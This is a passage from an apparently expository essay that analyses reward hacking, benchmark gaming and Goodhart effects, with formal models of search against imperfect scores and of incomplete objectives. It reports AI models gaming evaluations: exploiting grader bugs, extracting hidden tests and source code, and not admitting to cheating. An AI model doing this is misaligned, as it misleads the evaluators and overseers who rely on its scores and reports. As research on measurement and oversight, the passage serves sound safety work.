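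Neither rate measures how much worse the work is than it looks. A success rate counts the SQL database and the C compiler once each, although the compiler had a much larger realised gap. If each successful exploit creates a realised gap of 0.2 for system A and 0.9 for system B, gaming adds 0.018 to A's average gap and 0.081 to B's. Gaming therefore inflates B's results 4.5 times as much as A's, even though B has the same success rate and attempts exploits half as often.

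Gaming rates also depend on how hacks are counted. The model rankings in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* use runs of three games and count a run as hacked if the system hacked any of the three. A system that hacks 10% of games, each independently of the others, would hack 27% of such runs. The benchmark also counts reading the hidden answer as a hack, even if the system does not go on to win.

Rates from different task sets are even harder to compare. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that every model it tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat. In these tasks, models have to find hidden strings inside simulated environments. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game about 80% of its runs on an early version of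 MirrorCode. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes MirrorCode as a benchmark in which agents have to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code.

The two task sets offer different exploits, differ in how hard the honest work is, and use different definitions of cheating, so the gap in rates doesn't show that Claude is more than five times as inclined to cheat. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, avoids comparing numbers across papers when differences in method change what the numbers estimate.

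The wording of a prompt can change the gaming rate. In a 2025 METR experiment, whose results Rogero reproduces in a table, a model gamed the task in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. The table has no margins of error, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Capability scores can include gaming

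Comparing gaming rates with an established measure of capability does not avoid these difficulties, because those measures come from benchmarks, which systems can also game. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair. Rogero reports that the model judged 63% of the successful repairs to have come from retrieving a known solution, which would mean that gaming produced much of the score used to measure capability.

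METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tried to estimate the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that it is not how long the model can keep running.

METR (2026) counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the evaluation environment or used strategies the task disallowed. In one case, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

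METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours that was so wide partly because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

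The scoring rule also changes how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

No scoring rule is always right. Suppose a model could honestly solve 50 of 100 tasks, but it cheats on 20 of the 100 and every cheat passes. Whether a rule scores the model's capability correctly depends on which tasks the model cheats on.

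| Tasks on which the model cheats | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating discarded | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only tasks it could not solve | 50% | 62.5% | 70% |
| A random selection | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Only tasks it could have solved | 30% | 37.5% | 50% |

Each rule gives the true figure of 50% in exactly one case. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hacking rose with difficulty for most models, so the top row may often be the closest to what happens in practice, which favours METR's standard method. The same finding casts doubt on the benchmark's own "hack-free win rate", the share of games won among those without a hack. If a model hacks mostly in hard games, the remaining games are easier than average, and the rate overstates how often the model would win across all games without hacking.

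The scoring rule can even create a relationship between capability and gaming where none exists. Suppose two models can each honestly solve half of the tasks, but one cheats on a random 20% of them. If cheating counts as success, the cheating model scores 60% and the honest one 50%, so the cheating model appears more capable. If cheating counts as failure, the cheating model scores 40% and appears less capable.

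### What a usable capability variable needs

Testers can avoid this problem by measuring skill where no exploit is available. They can withhold the answers, cut off internet access and keep the grader on a separate machine. Removing every exploit is hard to guarantee, for the same reasons that nearly every score is hackable, and the precautions may also remove tools that honest work needs. The measure has to come from separate runs without exploits, because selecting the honest runs from an exploitable test brings back the problem with the hack-free win rate.

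Testers can instead check each success independently. Beigi and colleagues could do this automatically because they had a complete set of tests that the training reward did not use. Few longer tasks come with such a set, so testers often have to examine what the system did. The system's own account is weak evidence. AISI found that models did not reliably report cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

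Inspecting the environment at the start and the answer at the end is not enough either, because *BenchShield* found that agents did legitimate work first and exploited the environment partway through. It recommends checking the environment for exploitable properties and recording, during the run, whether an attempted exploit reached the reward. Any exploit the check misses still counts as honest skill, so even METR's estimate of 11.3 hours could be too high.

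METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. This evidence is reasonable grounds for a broad judgement about risk, but it is less useful for testing a formula that links capability to gaming. The trend does not show how this model departs from it, and the other scores would need the same checks.

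## More search against an imperfect score

Of all the parts of capability, search reach is the easiest to put into a formula. Suppose a system produces n candidate solutions, a scorer grades them, and the principal receives the one with the highest score. Engineers use this procedure with language models and call it *best-of-n*. A larger n means a wider search. Each candidate's score S is its intended value V plus an error E:

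S = V + E

The model leaves out skill at the task. A more skilled system would also produce better candidates, but here the candidates come from the same source for every n. The next two calculations use invented numbers for illustration, and all quantities are in standard deviations of V.

### Ordinary error

Let V and E be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score, V + E, then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest score among 100 candidates averages √2 × 2.51, or 3.55. Because V and E vary equally, each contributes half of that on average, or 1.77. With 10,000 candidates, the highest score averages 5.45, and V and E contribute 2.72 each.

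The realised gap, which is the winner's error, has therefore grown from 1.77 to 2.72. The principal is still better off, because the intended value of the work has risen by the same amount. The best candidate in the pool has an average value of 2.51 when n is 100 and 3.85 when n is 10,000, so the shortfall, which is the value the principal misses out on, has also grown, from 0.73 to 1.13.

A principal who knows how noisy the score is can predict this gap and correct for it by halving every score. Halving doesn't change the ranking, though, so the principal would need a more accurate score to pick a better candidate.

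### A rare defect

In a different example, the error is not normally distributed. The score is exactly right for 999 candidates in 1,000, but the remaining one triggers a bug in the grader that adds 10 to its score. Whether a candidate triggers the bug is unrelated to its quality.

| Candidates (n) | Chance that the pool contains a defective score | Average intended value of the winner | Average realised gap | Average shortfall |
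|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.37 | 6.32 | 1.87 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.50 | 10.00 | 2.35 |

Between 10 and 100 candidates, wider search helps. The pool usually contains no defective score, so the winner really is the best candidate.

Widening the search from 100 to 1,000 candidates makes the winner worse on average. A defective score adds a bonus of 10, which outweighs any realistic difference in quality, so a candidate with a defective score wins whenever one is present. If there is exactly one, it wins regardless of its quality, which is 0 on average.

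By 10,000 candidates, search is helping again. A pool of that size contains about ten defective scores, all with the same bonus, so the score ranks those ten candidates correctly against one another. The principal therefore receives roughly the best of ten, which is why the last value in the table is so close to the first. The table misses the lowest point, about 0.9 at around 2,500 candidates. A million candidates would bring the value back up to about 3.2, which a search of only 1,000 would reach without the bug.

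Putting the normal error back lowers the four values to about 1.1, 1.6, 1.0 and 1.1 without changing the pattern.

A principal who knew about this bug could ignore every score above 6 and get an average value of about 3.85 from 10,000 candidates. In the normal case, high scores were too high on average but still tended to belong to the better candidates, so discarding them would have been a mistake.

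### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Both examples illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the popular form that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it, the law holds that a measure stops working well once people start aiming for it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four kinds of the effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant had distinguished.

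The first example shows *regressional* Goodhart. The score differs from the goal by some noise, so choosing the highest score also chooses favourable noise. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the relationship between score and goal changes at the extremes, as in the second example once scores pass about 6.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the score and the goal are correlated for a reason that selection doesn't preserve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a learned scorer may reward length. Selecting on its score then yields longer answers that are no better. They expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

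*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when an agent deliberately manipulates the score. The additive model with a fixed error distribution can't represent this, because its errors don't depend on what the agent does. Gao and colleagues excluded it from their findings because their models were too weak to carry out adversarial strategies, and they warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

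### How large the errors can get

In the second example, the value recovered because every defective score had the same bonus. If the bonuses had varied greatly, a wider search would have kept finding larger ones. The effect of a wider search depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error shrinks as the error gets larger. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. A common example is a power law, under which doubling the size of an error divides its probability by a roughly constant number.

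*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models optimisation as keeping only the top-scoring fraction of candidates and then shrinking that fraction. The table gives the paper's main results for errors in the score that are independent of intended value.

| Intended value | Error | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Value keeps rising, while its correlation with the score among the top candidates fades very slowly |
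| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Value rises, then levels off below its maximum |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Value rises, then falls back to the average of unselected candidates |
| Power law | Power law with a much thinner tail | Score and value agree almost perfectly among the top candidates |
| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail | Score and value become negatively correlated among the top candidates |

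In the third row, value cannot exceed 1, so a very high score must be almost entirely error and is a poor guide to value. The correlation between score and value turns negative for a while. A candidate with low value needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, errors that exceed a higher cutoff also exceed it by more on average. Among the candidates that pass, those with lower value therefore tend to have higher scores.

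El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough guide for such cases. If the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, keeping less than about the top 14% may be counterproductive, and safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. When the errors are normally distributed, selection can be far stricter before the correlation disappears.

Selection on an imperfect score can do worse than choosing at random only if the errors are related to value. When errors are independent of value, however heavy their tails, a candidate of higher value always has at least as good a chance of passing a given threshold, so the average value of those that pass is at least the average of the whole pool. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of value, but have heavier tails when value is low. Raising the threshold then selects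 for the worst candidates, and the expected value of those selected falls without limit.

Real exploits often have this structure. The lookup table that was accepted as a C compiler scored well because it did none of the work of compiling. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how habit-forming its content is. The designers' measure and the true goal have a correlation of 0.8 across the algorithm's possible settings. Among 100,000 settings, the best scores 56,539 on the true goal, but the one that scores highest on the designers' measure scores 986 on the true goal.

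Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. They first let value and error be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold s, the expected value of the candidates that score above it is approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × s

With equal variances and no covariance, this is half the threshold, as in the first example. (One line of the paper writes the goal as the measure plus the error, but its results use the measure as the goal plus the error, as here.) The numerator, a + c, is the covariance between value and score. In this case, if value and score are positively correlated initially, value keeps rising however strict the selection becomes, even though their correlation among the top candidates fades to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome "benign".

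In their second case, value follows an exponential distribution, so it can't go below zero, while errors have a heavy tail and the largest ones occur at low values. As selection gets stricter, expected value falls to zero. They call this "strong" Goodhart, a narrower use of "strong" than in the 2024 paper, where it meant a negative correlation among the top candidates. Surprisingly, value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because under the link they assume between error and value, a large error then comes with an even lower value. The heaviness of the tail therefore isn't enough to predict how much harm the errors will do.

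More search can also stop helping when errors have thin tails, if the errors depend on value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that expected value grows without limit if value has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it, with tails thinner than any exponential. The paper also gives a counterexample for dependent errors. Candidates whose value is within one standard deviation of the mean have normally distributed errors, and all other candidates are scored exactly right. The errors average zero at every level of value, but extreme scores come almost entirely from the candidates near the mean, so the value of the selected candidates stops growing.

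### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers who train a language model against a learned score usually try to keep it close to where it started. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a *reward model* learns to predict people's ratings, and training then raises the language model's reward while penalising its distance from the original model. The usual distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the new model P produces output x with probability P(x), and the original model Q does so with probability Q(x), then

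KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Training maximises the average score minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers hope the reward model is accurate enough near the original model, where most of its training data lies.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope can fail if the score has a heavy tail. For any target score and any KL limit above zero, some model exceeds the target while staying within the limit. It does so by behaving like the original model almost all the time and very occasionally producing an output with an enormous score.

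Suppose the original model scores above t with probability t⁻³, which is a power law. A new model that scores above 1,000 once in every 1,000 outputs gains at least about 1 point on average, and its KL divergence from the original is about 0.013. One that scores above a million once in every million outputs gains at least as much, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00003. If the original probability were e⁻ᵗ instead, so that the distribution was not heavy-tailed, the KL divergence would be about 1 in both cases.

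The new model behaves almost exactly like the original, so its intended value hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but "catastrophic" is misleading here because only the score is absurd and the model is no worse than the original.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but training may not find one. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence would more likely both grow during training, in which case intended value might grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed limit. Once scores are large, a model can raise its average score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and stay within the limit by lowering the quality of its ordinary outputs.

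A score with an upper limit, such as the share of tests passed, removes the problem. But a limit can distort the objective when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. A trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

Kwa and colleagues tested one small and one medium-sized open reward model, and both seemed to have thin-tailed scores. On ordinary generated text, the medium model's scores looked approximately normal. The researchers also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. If 1% of a chatbot's outputs were the best string they found, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of more than 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it couldn't rule out rarer and more extreme scores.

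### Overoptimisation curves

The experiments of Gao and colleagues in 2022 shaped most later discussion of search against learned scores. Asking people to judge every output would have been expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of the principal. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against those proxies by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell, which they called *overoptimisation*. The fall was less pronounced when the proxy was larger or had more training data, so a better proxy allowed more search before the gold score began to fall.

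Kwa and colleagues' tests suggest that reward models have thin-tailed errors. If so, errors independent of value should not have caused the fall in Gao's experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments probably depended on value, perhaps because text that triggers a large error also has features that people dislike. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open models they tested. Their tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

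Nor does every imperfect score lead to a rise followed by a fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, identify four possible patterns as n increases:

- true reward rises throughout;
- it rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking;
- it falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking;
- it falls from the start.

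They state a theorem that, for best-of-n and similar methods, average true reward has at most one turning point, whatever the true reward is, provided that it is bounded and never negative. This seems too strong. In the example with the rare defect, value rises, falls and rises again. Limiting V to within six standard deviations of its mean and then adding 6 to it would satisfy the theorem's conditions and leave both turning points in place. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the average intended value of candidates at each score changes direction at most once as the score increases. In the defect example it changes direction twice, because it rises with the score, drops sharply where the defective scores begin, and then rises again. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found a rise, a fall and a second rise in a numerical calculation with another error distribution, though they caution that the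 computation may be unreliable.

Khalaf and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the number of candidates, n, at which true reward peaks, provided there is a single peak. It uses a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. They also study soft selection, which picks a candidate at random but gives higher-scoring candidates better odds. In one test, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more candidates, soft selection with the right amount of randomness achieved about 10% more true reward than always taking the top scorer.

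They then repeated the gold-model experiment with 800 prompts and 12,600 responses per prompt, and true reward again sometimes peaked and then declined. Soft selection could reach the peak without the decline. Both remedies need some true scores for calibration, and a principal doesn't have these when the work is too long or difficult to check.

### How training can turn against the goal

Unlike best-of-n, which selects among finished outputs, reinforcement learning changes behaviour step by step. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains geometrically why true reward can rise and then fall during training. As in the proof that nearly every score is hackable, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward rises steadily in one direction. Together, these points form a polytope, a solid with flat sides. Each corner is a deterministic policy, which always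 takes the same action in a given state.

In a flat version of this space, the score could rise towards the north-east and intended value towards the east-south-east, 67.5 degrees apart. A training process that starts in the interior and follows the score heads north-east. Intended value also rises along the way, because the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees.

Suppose the process then reaches a north-south wall on the eastern side. It can't go further east, but it can still raise the score by following the wall north. North is 112.5 degrees from the direction in which intended value rises, so intended value now falls. Neither the scoring rule nor the goal has changed, but the process has run out of moves that improve both the score and intended value.

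This explanation accounts for several features of the curves. A weak optimiser may stop before it reaches a wall, and so do no harm. A stronger one changes direction at each wall it meets, and the new direction may lead away from the goal. This is less likely when the angle between score and goal is smaller, which fits the finding that overoptimisation is less severe with better reward models.

The paper's experiments used small simulated environments such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards and proxies at various distances from them. True reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of cases. That figure depends on how the experiments generated rewards, so it doesn't estimate how common the problem is in real training, but it shows that continued optimisation of an imperfect score isn't always harmful.

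A designer who knows an upper limit on the angle can avoid the fall by stopping training early. The score rises more slowly for each unit of distance as training continues, and the method stops training when this rate is too low to guarantee that the true reward is still rising. In the experiments this prevented every fall, but it also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This happens because training stops as soon as reward might fall under any goal consistent with the limit, even if it would have kept rising under the actual goal.

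### Distance does not rank vulnerability

These results might suggest that a system is more at risk the further it has moved from its starting policy. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, examines this idea for three ways of improving a language model's score: changing its weights by training, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt. Distance does limit how much the realised gap can change. If the error always lies within a range of width M, the average gap can differ from the original model's by at most

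M × √(KL / 2)

When the KL divergence exceeds 2, this limit exceeds M and is uninformative, because an average error can't change by more than the whole range. The divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. It equals this when scores vary continuously, as they do in both invented examples above, and it then passes 2 at 20 candidates. In the example with the rare defect, the limit therefore stops being useful well before search begins to do harm.

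Even a small KL divergence doesn't determine which of two systems has the larger gap. Wahi gives an example with three possible outputs, which the original model produces equally often. All three are worthless, but the score gives 1 to the second output and 0 to the others, so the original model has a realised gap of 1/3.

| | Probabilities of the three outputs | KL divergence from the original | Realised gap |
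|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Changed model A | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Changed model B | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

Model B has moved slightly towards the output that the score overrates. Model A has moved about twenty times as far, but away from that output.

In a second example, Wahi compares two faulty scores for the same five outputs. The first score overrates two rare outputs of poor quality. With this score, best-of-n raises the average intended value from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68 at eight candidates, after which the value declines towards 0.10. A more restricted method, which stands in for prompt changes of limited strength, can't concentrate on the rarest output and ends at 0.60. The second score overrates the most common output, which is worthless. With this score, best-of-n lowers the average intended value from the start, and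 the restricted method falls to 0.04. The restriction therefore protected the system from the error on rare outputs but not from the error on an output it already produced often.

Wahi does prove one general ordering. Suppose the specification gap is measured by the largest overestimate among the policies a system can produce. If one system can produce every policy that another can, its gap is at least as large, because it can also produce the other system's most overestimated policy. Being able to produce more policies therefore can't reduce the gap, but it may still improve the policy the system chooses.

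### Whether anyone can see the turn coming

Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion from the results on tails in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. They call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems, since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

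The theorems don't establish the first claim, because they show what follows from each kind of error but not how common each kind is. If errors are independent and thin-tailed, value can keep growing, and independent errors of any kind can't reduce value below the average it would have without selection. Maier and colleagues would need evidence that the errors in real training depend on value in the harmful way. Gao's curves are some evidence of this for learned reward models, but better reward models weakened the effect in those experiments.

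Their second claim is more convincing for tasks where the principal can't check many results. Khalaf and colleagues find the peak by measuring true scores, which works only if the sample contains the errors that matter. In the example with the rare defect, a tester who carefully checked 100 candidates would have a 90% chance of seeing no defective score. The tester would then conclude that the score was perfect, and a search through 1,000 candidates would usually return a defective one.

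## Requirements the score leaves out

An accurate score can still mislead if it doesn't measure everything the principal wants. For example, the SQL tests never combined the features. A more capable system can put its extra ability into the measured requirements and neglect the rest. How much the principal loses depends on whether the requirements compete for the same resources and whether the system gives the omitted ones any weight. Economists worked out the basic theory for human workers around 1990.

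### Paying for part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. A model with only one kind of effort can't represent the critics' worry, because pay then affects only how hard people work. With several kinds of effort, pay also affects what people work on.

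In their main model, an agent divides attention among several tasks, and the burden on the agent depends only on the total. Up to some limit, the agent is happy to work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how that attention is divided.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner wants the work finished on time, which is easy to measure, and done with care, which is not. On a fixed wage, the contractor works up to the limit and divides the time as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, every hour spent on care costs the contractor money. The contractor then spends all the hours on punctuality, and work done without any care is worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is the best contract here among those that pay a fixed sum plus a rate for measured performance.

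The result is this extreme because care is essential and because the two tasks are perfect substitutes for the contractor, who minds only the total effort. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach higher-order thinking, rewarding the first would also help the second. An omitted requirement is therefore neglected only when effort on the measured ones makes it harder to meet.

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies contracts whose measure differs from the principal's objective. Such contracts generally fail to produce the best effort even when the agent doesn't mind risk, and their efficiency depends on how the measure relates to the objective. Prendergast (1999) credits both papers with the general result that paying for some tasks moves effort towards them and away from unpaid ones. Economists call this multitasking. The theory predicts that complex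 jobs will usually lack explicit performance pay.

Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning can't follow that advice, because training needs a score. Another idea from Holmstrom and Milgrom may apply better. They find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, and offer strong incentives only to the first.

### How much an incomplete score can cost

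*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how bad the neglect can become when an AI system pursues only its score. The modeled world has L attributes, and the principal's utility (the intended value) rises with each of them. The attributes draw on shared resources, so they can't all be high at once. The score depends on only J of them, where J < L. A robot changes the world step by step and, in the long run, maximizes the score. It gives the omitted attributes no weight, so λ, the weight it places on the score, is 1.

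One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers score the system only on ad revenue and engagement quality. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space.

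Suppose the four attributes have invented starting values of 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a utility of 18. The system might first raise both scored attributes to 5 while the other two fall to 5, which brings utility to its maximum of 20. If the system continues, the attributes end at 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0. The score has risen from 6 to 10 to 14.14, but utility has fallen to 14.14, below its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility was eventually lost whichever two attributes they put in the score.

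Under their first theorem, if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little further, spend the freed resources on a scored attribute and raise the score.

In the recommendation example, the loss is limited because pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. Their second theorem concerns worlds where lowering an attribute always frees resources. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the score fully will eventually bring utility to or below that level if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. They prove that this holds for every incomplete score exactly when, for each level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. In practice, this condition means that moving the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible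 or undesirable.

The condition holds in a small invented case where two requirements share two units of a resource, and the quality of each is the natural logarithm of the amount it receives. An even split gives each a quality of 0. If the score measures only the first requirement, a robot can raise that requirement's quality to at most 0.69, by taking nearly everything from the second. If the second's quality can fall no lower than −10, total utility ends at −9.3. If the floor is −100, it ends at −99.3. Taking the last of the second requirement's share barely raises the score, but nothing in the robot's objective makes it stop.

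The condition fails if the trade is always even. If utility is the sum of two attributes and the resource limit also applies to their sum, the robot can keep raising one and lowering the other by the same amount without changing utility. Utility falls only if the trade gets worse as it continues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this through an attribute's *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of shared resource spent on it. Sensitivity usually falls as an attribute grows, because each further unit adds less utility or takes more of the resource.

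The theorem describes where optimisation ends up, so it doesn't imply that a slightly more capable robot does worse than a slightly less capable one. In the recommendation example, the early gains in the score were good for everyone. Applying the theorem also requires knowing how bad the outcome could get on an omitted requirement. The worst case is tolerable for error messages in a key-value store, but much more serious for access control in a bank's database.

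### Protecting the omitted requirements

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies and a combination of them. One is to make the robot hold the omitted attributes constant. If the score also assigns the same value to the remaining attributes as the principal does, every gain in score is an equal gain in utility. This is difficult because the robot has to leave alone many things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to approximate it by penalising changes to the world in general.

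The other remedy is to let the principal change the score, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the robot may be wasteful, because it could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in score before the principal reacts. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which takes resources from omitted attributes only if it uses them for the scored ones.

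The principal should then score the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. In the recommendation example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. At the invented starting point, this is 1/6 for ad revenue and engagement and 1/12 for the other two attributes, so ad revenue and engagement were the right ones to score at the start. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and the principal should stop.

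The guarantee holds only near the current state, so the robot must not change the world much between updates. A faster robot needs more frequent supervision. The robot must also not interfere with the updates.

Together, the two remedies reach the best possible state if utility is concave and the constraint is convex (roughly, each further gain in an attribute adds less utility and takes more resources). Neither remedy is certain to do so alone. At each step, the principal scores the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot moves resources between those two while holding all the others constant. The proof needs the assumptions behind both remedies, including that the robot can leave unscored attributes unchanged.

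### An agent that gives the omissions some weight

The agent in Wang and Huang's model, which divides a budget B of effort among N qualities, cares somewhat about what the score omits. Each quality rises with the effort spent on it, but at a diminishing rate. The principal gives quality i the weight wᵢ, and the score gives a measured quality the weight rᵢ. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

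λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for the K measured qualities,

(1 − λ)wᵢ for the omitted ones.

Under Proposition 1, such an agent neglects the omitted qualities and causes a shortfall for any λ between 0 and 1.

When every quality receives some effort, the proof uses the ratio of the agent's weight to the principal's. This ratio is 1 − λ for an omitted quality and higher for a measured one, because the score adds to the agent's weight. An agent that divides its effort optimally gets the same marginal return from every quality. If it gave one omitted quality at least the amount of effort that is best for the principal, it would therefore have to give every other omitted quality at least its best amount and every measured quality more than its best amount. The total would exceed the budget, so the agent must give every omitted quality less than its best amount. Since only one division is best for the principal,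 the agent's division is worth less to the principal.

Suppose there are four qualities, two of them measured, and every w and r equals 1. Each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, so the agent's effort on a quality is proportional to the square of its weight on that quality. With λ = 0.5, the agent's weights are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so each measured quality gets four times as much effort as each omitted one.

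| λ | Budget B | Effort on the four qualities | Value | Best value | Shortfall | Relative shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 40, 40, 10, 10 | 18.97 | 20 | 1.03 | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 160, 160, 40, 40 | 37.95 | 40 | 2.05 | 5.1% |
| 1 | 100 | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 20 | 5.86 | 29.3% |
| 1 | 400 | 200, 200, 0, 0 | 28.28 | 40 | 11.72 | 29.3% |

When λ is 0.5, quadrupling the budget doubles the shortfall but leaves the relative shortfall unchanged. The omitted qualities still improve, from 3.16 to 6.32 each. A principal who owns the results is better off with the stronger agent, although more is lost to misdirected effort. If λ is 1, the omitted qualities stay at zero however large the budget is.

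With λ = 1 and a budget of 100, the agent reaches the same final state as the recommendation system. A quality here is the square root of its effort, so the squares of the qualities add up to the budget, the same constraint as in that example. The loss can't exceed the best value because a quality with no effort is worth zero. It could be unlimited only if qualities could fall far below zero.

The shortfall's growth with the budget B also depends on making each quality the square root of its effort. If each quality is ln(1 + effort), with λ = 0.5, the shortfall stays at about 0.24 for any budget large enough to give every quality some effort. If each quality follows 1 − e^(−effort), which levels off at 1, the shortfall falls from 0.089 at a budget of 4 to 0.004 at a budget of 16, because even the neglected qualities get enough effort to come close to 1. All three functions satisfy the model's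 assumptions, so Proposition 1 is compatible with a shortfall that grows, stays constant or almost disappears as capability rises.

This last kind of improvement needs some internalisation. If λ is 1 and each of the four qualities levels off at 1, total value never exceeds 2 out of a possible 4.

Wang and Huang also note that effort spent on a measured quality can improve an omitted one. For example, an agent that builds a sound shared record of columns to support JOIN has also done part of what combined queries require. They expect such overlaps to reduce the neglect but not eliminate it, as long as some omitted quality doesn't fully depend on the measured ones.

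But Holmstrom and Milgrom's model doesn't represent faked quality, because in it a measured quality rises only when the agent does work that improves it. They mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 after giving her geography pupils answers to the state's tests of basic skills. She faked the results rather than neglecting one skill to teach another. The lookup table that passed for a C compiler was a similar case, and a count of omitted requirements would not have predicted it.

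### Predicting which qualities suffer

Wang and Huang want to predict the direction of gaming before anyone deploys the system. For each quality they define a *distortion index*, Dᵢ, which is the agent's weight divided by the principal's:
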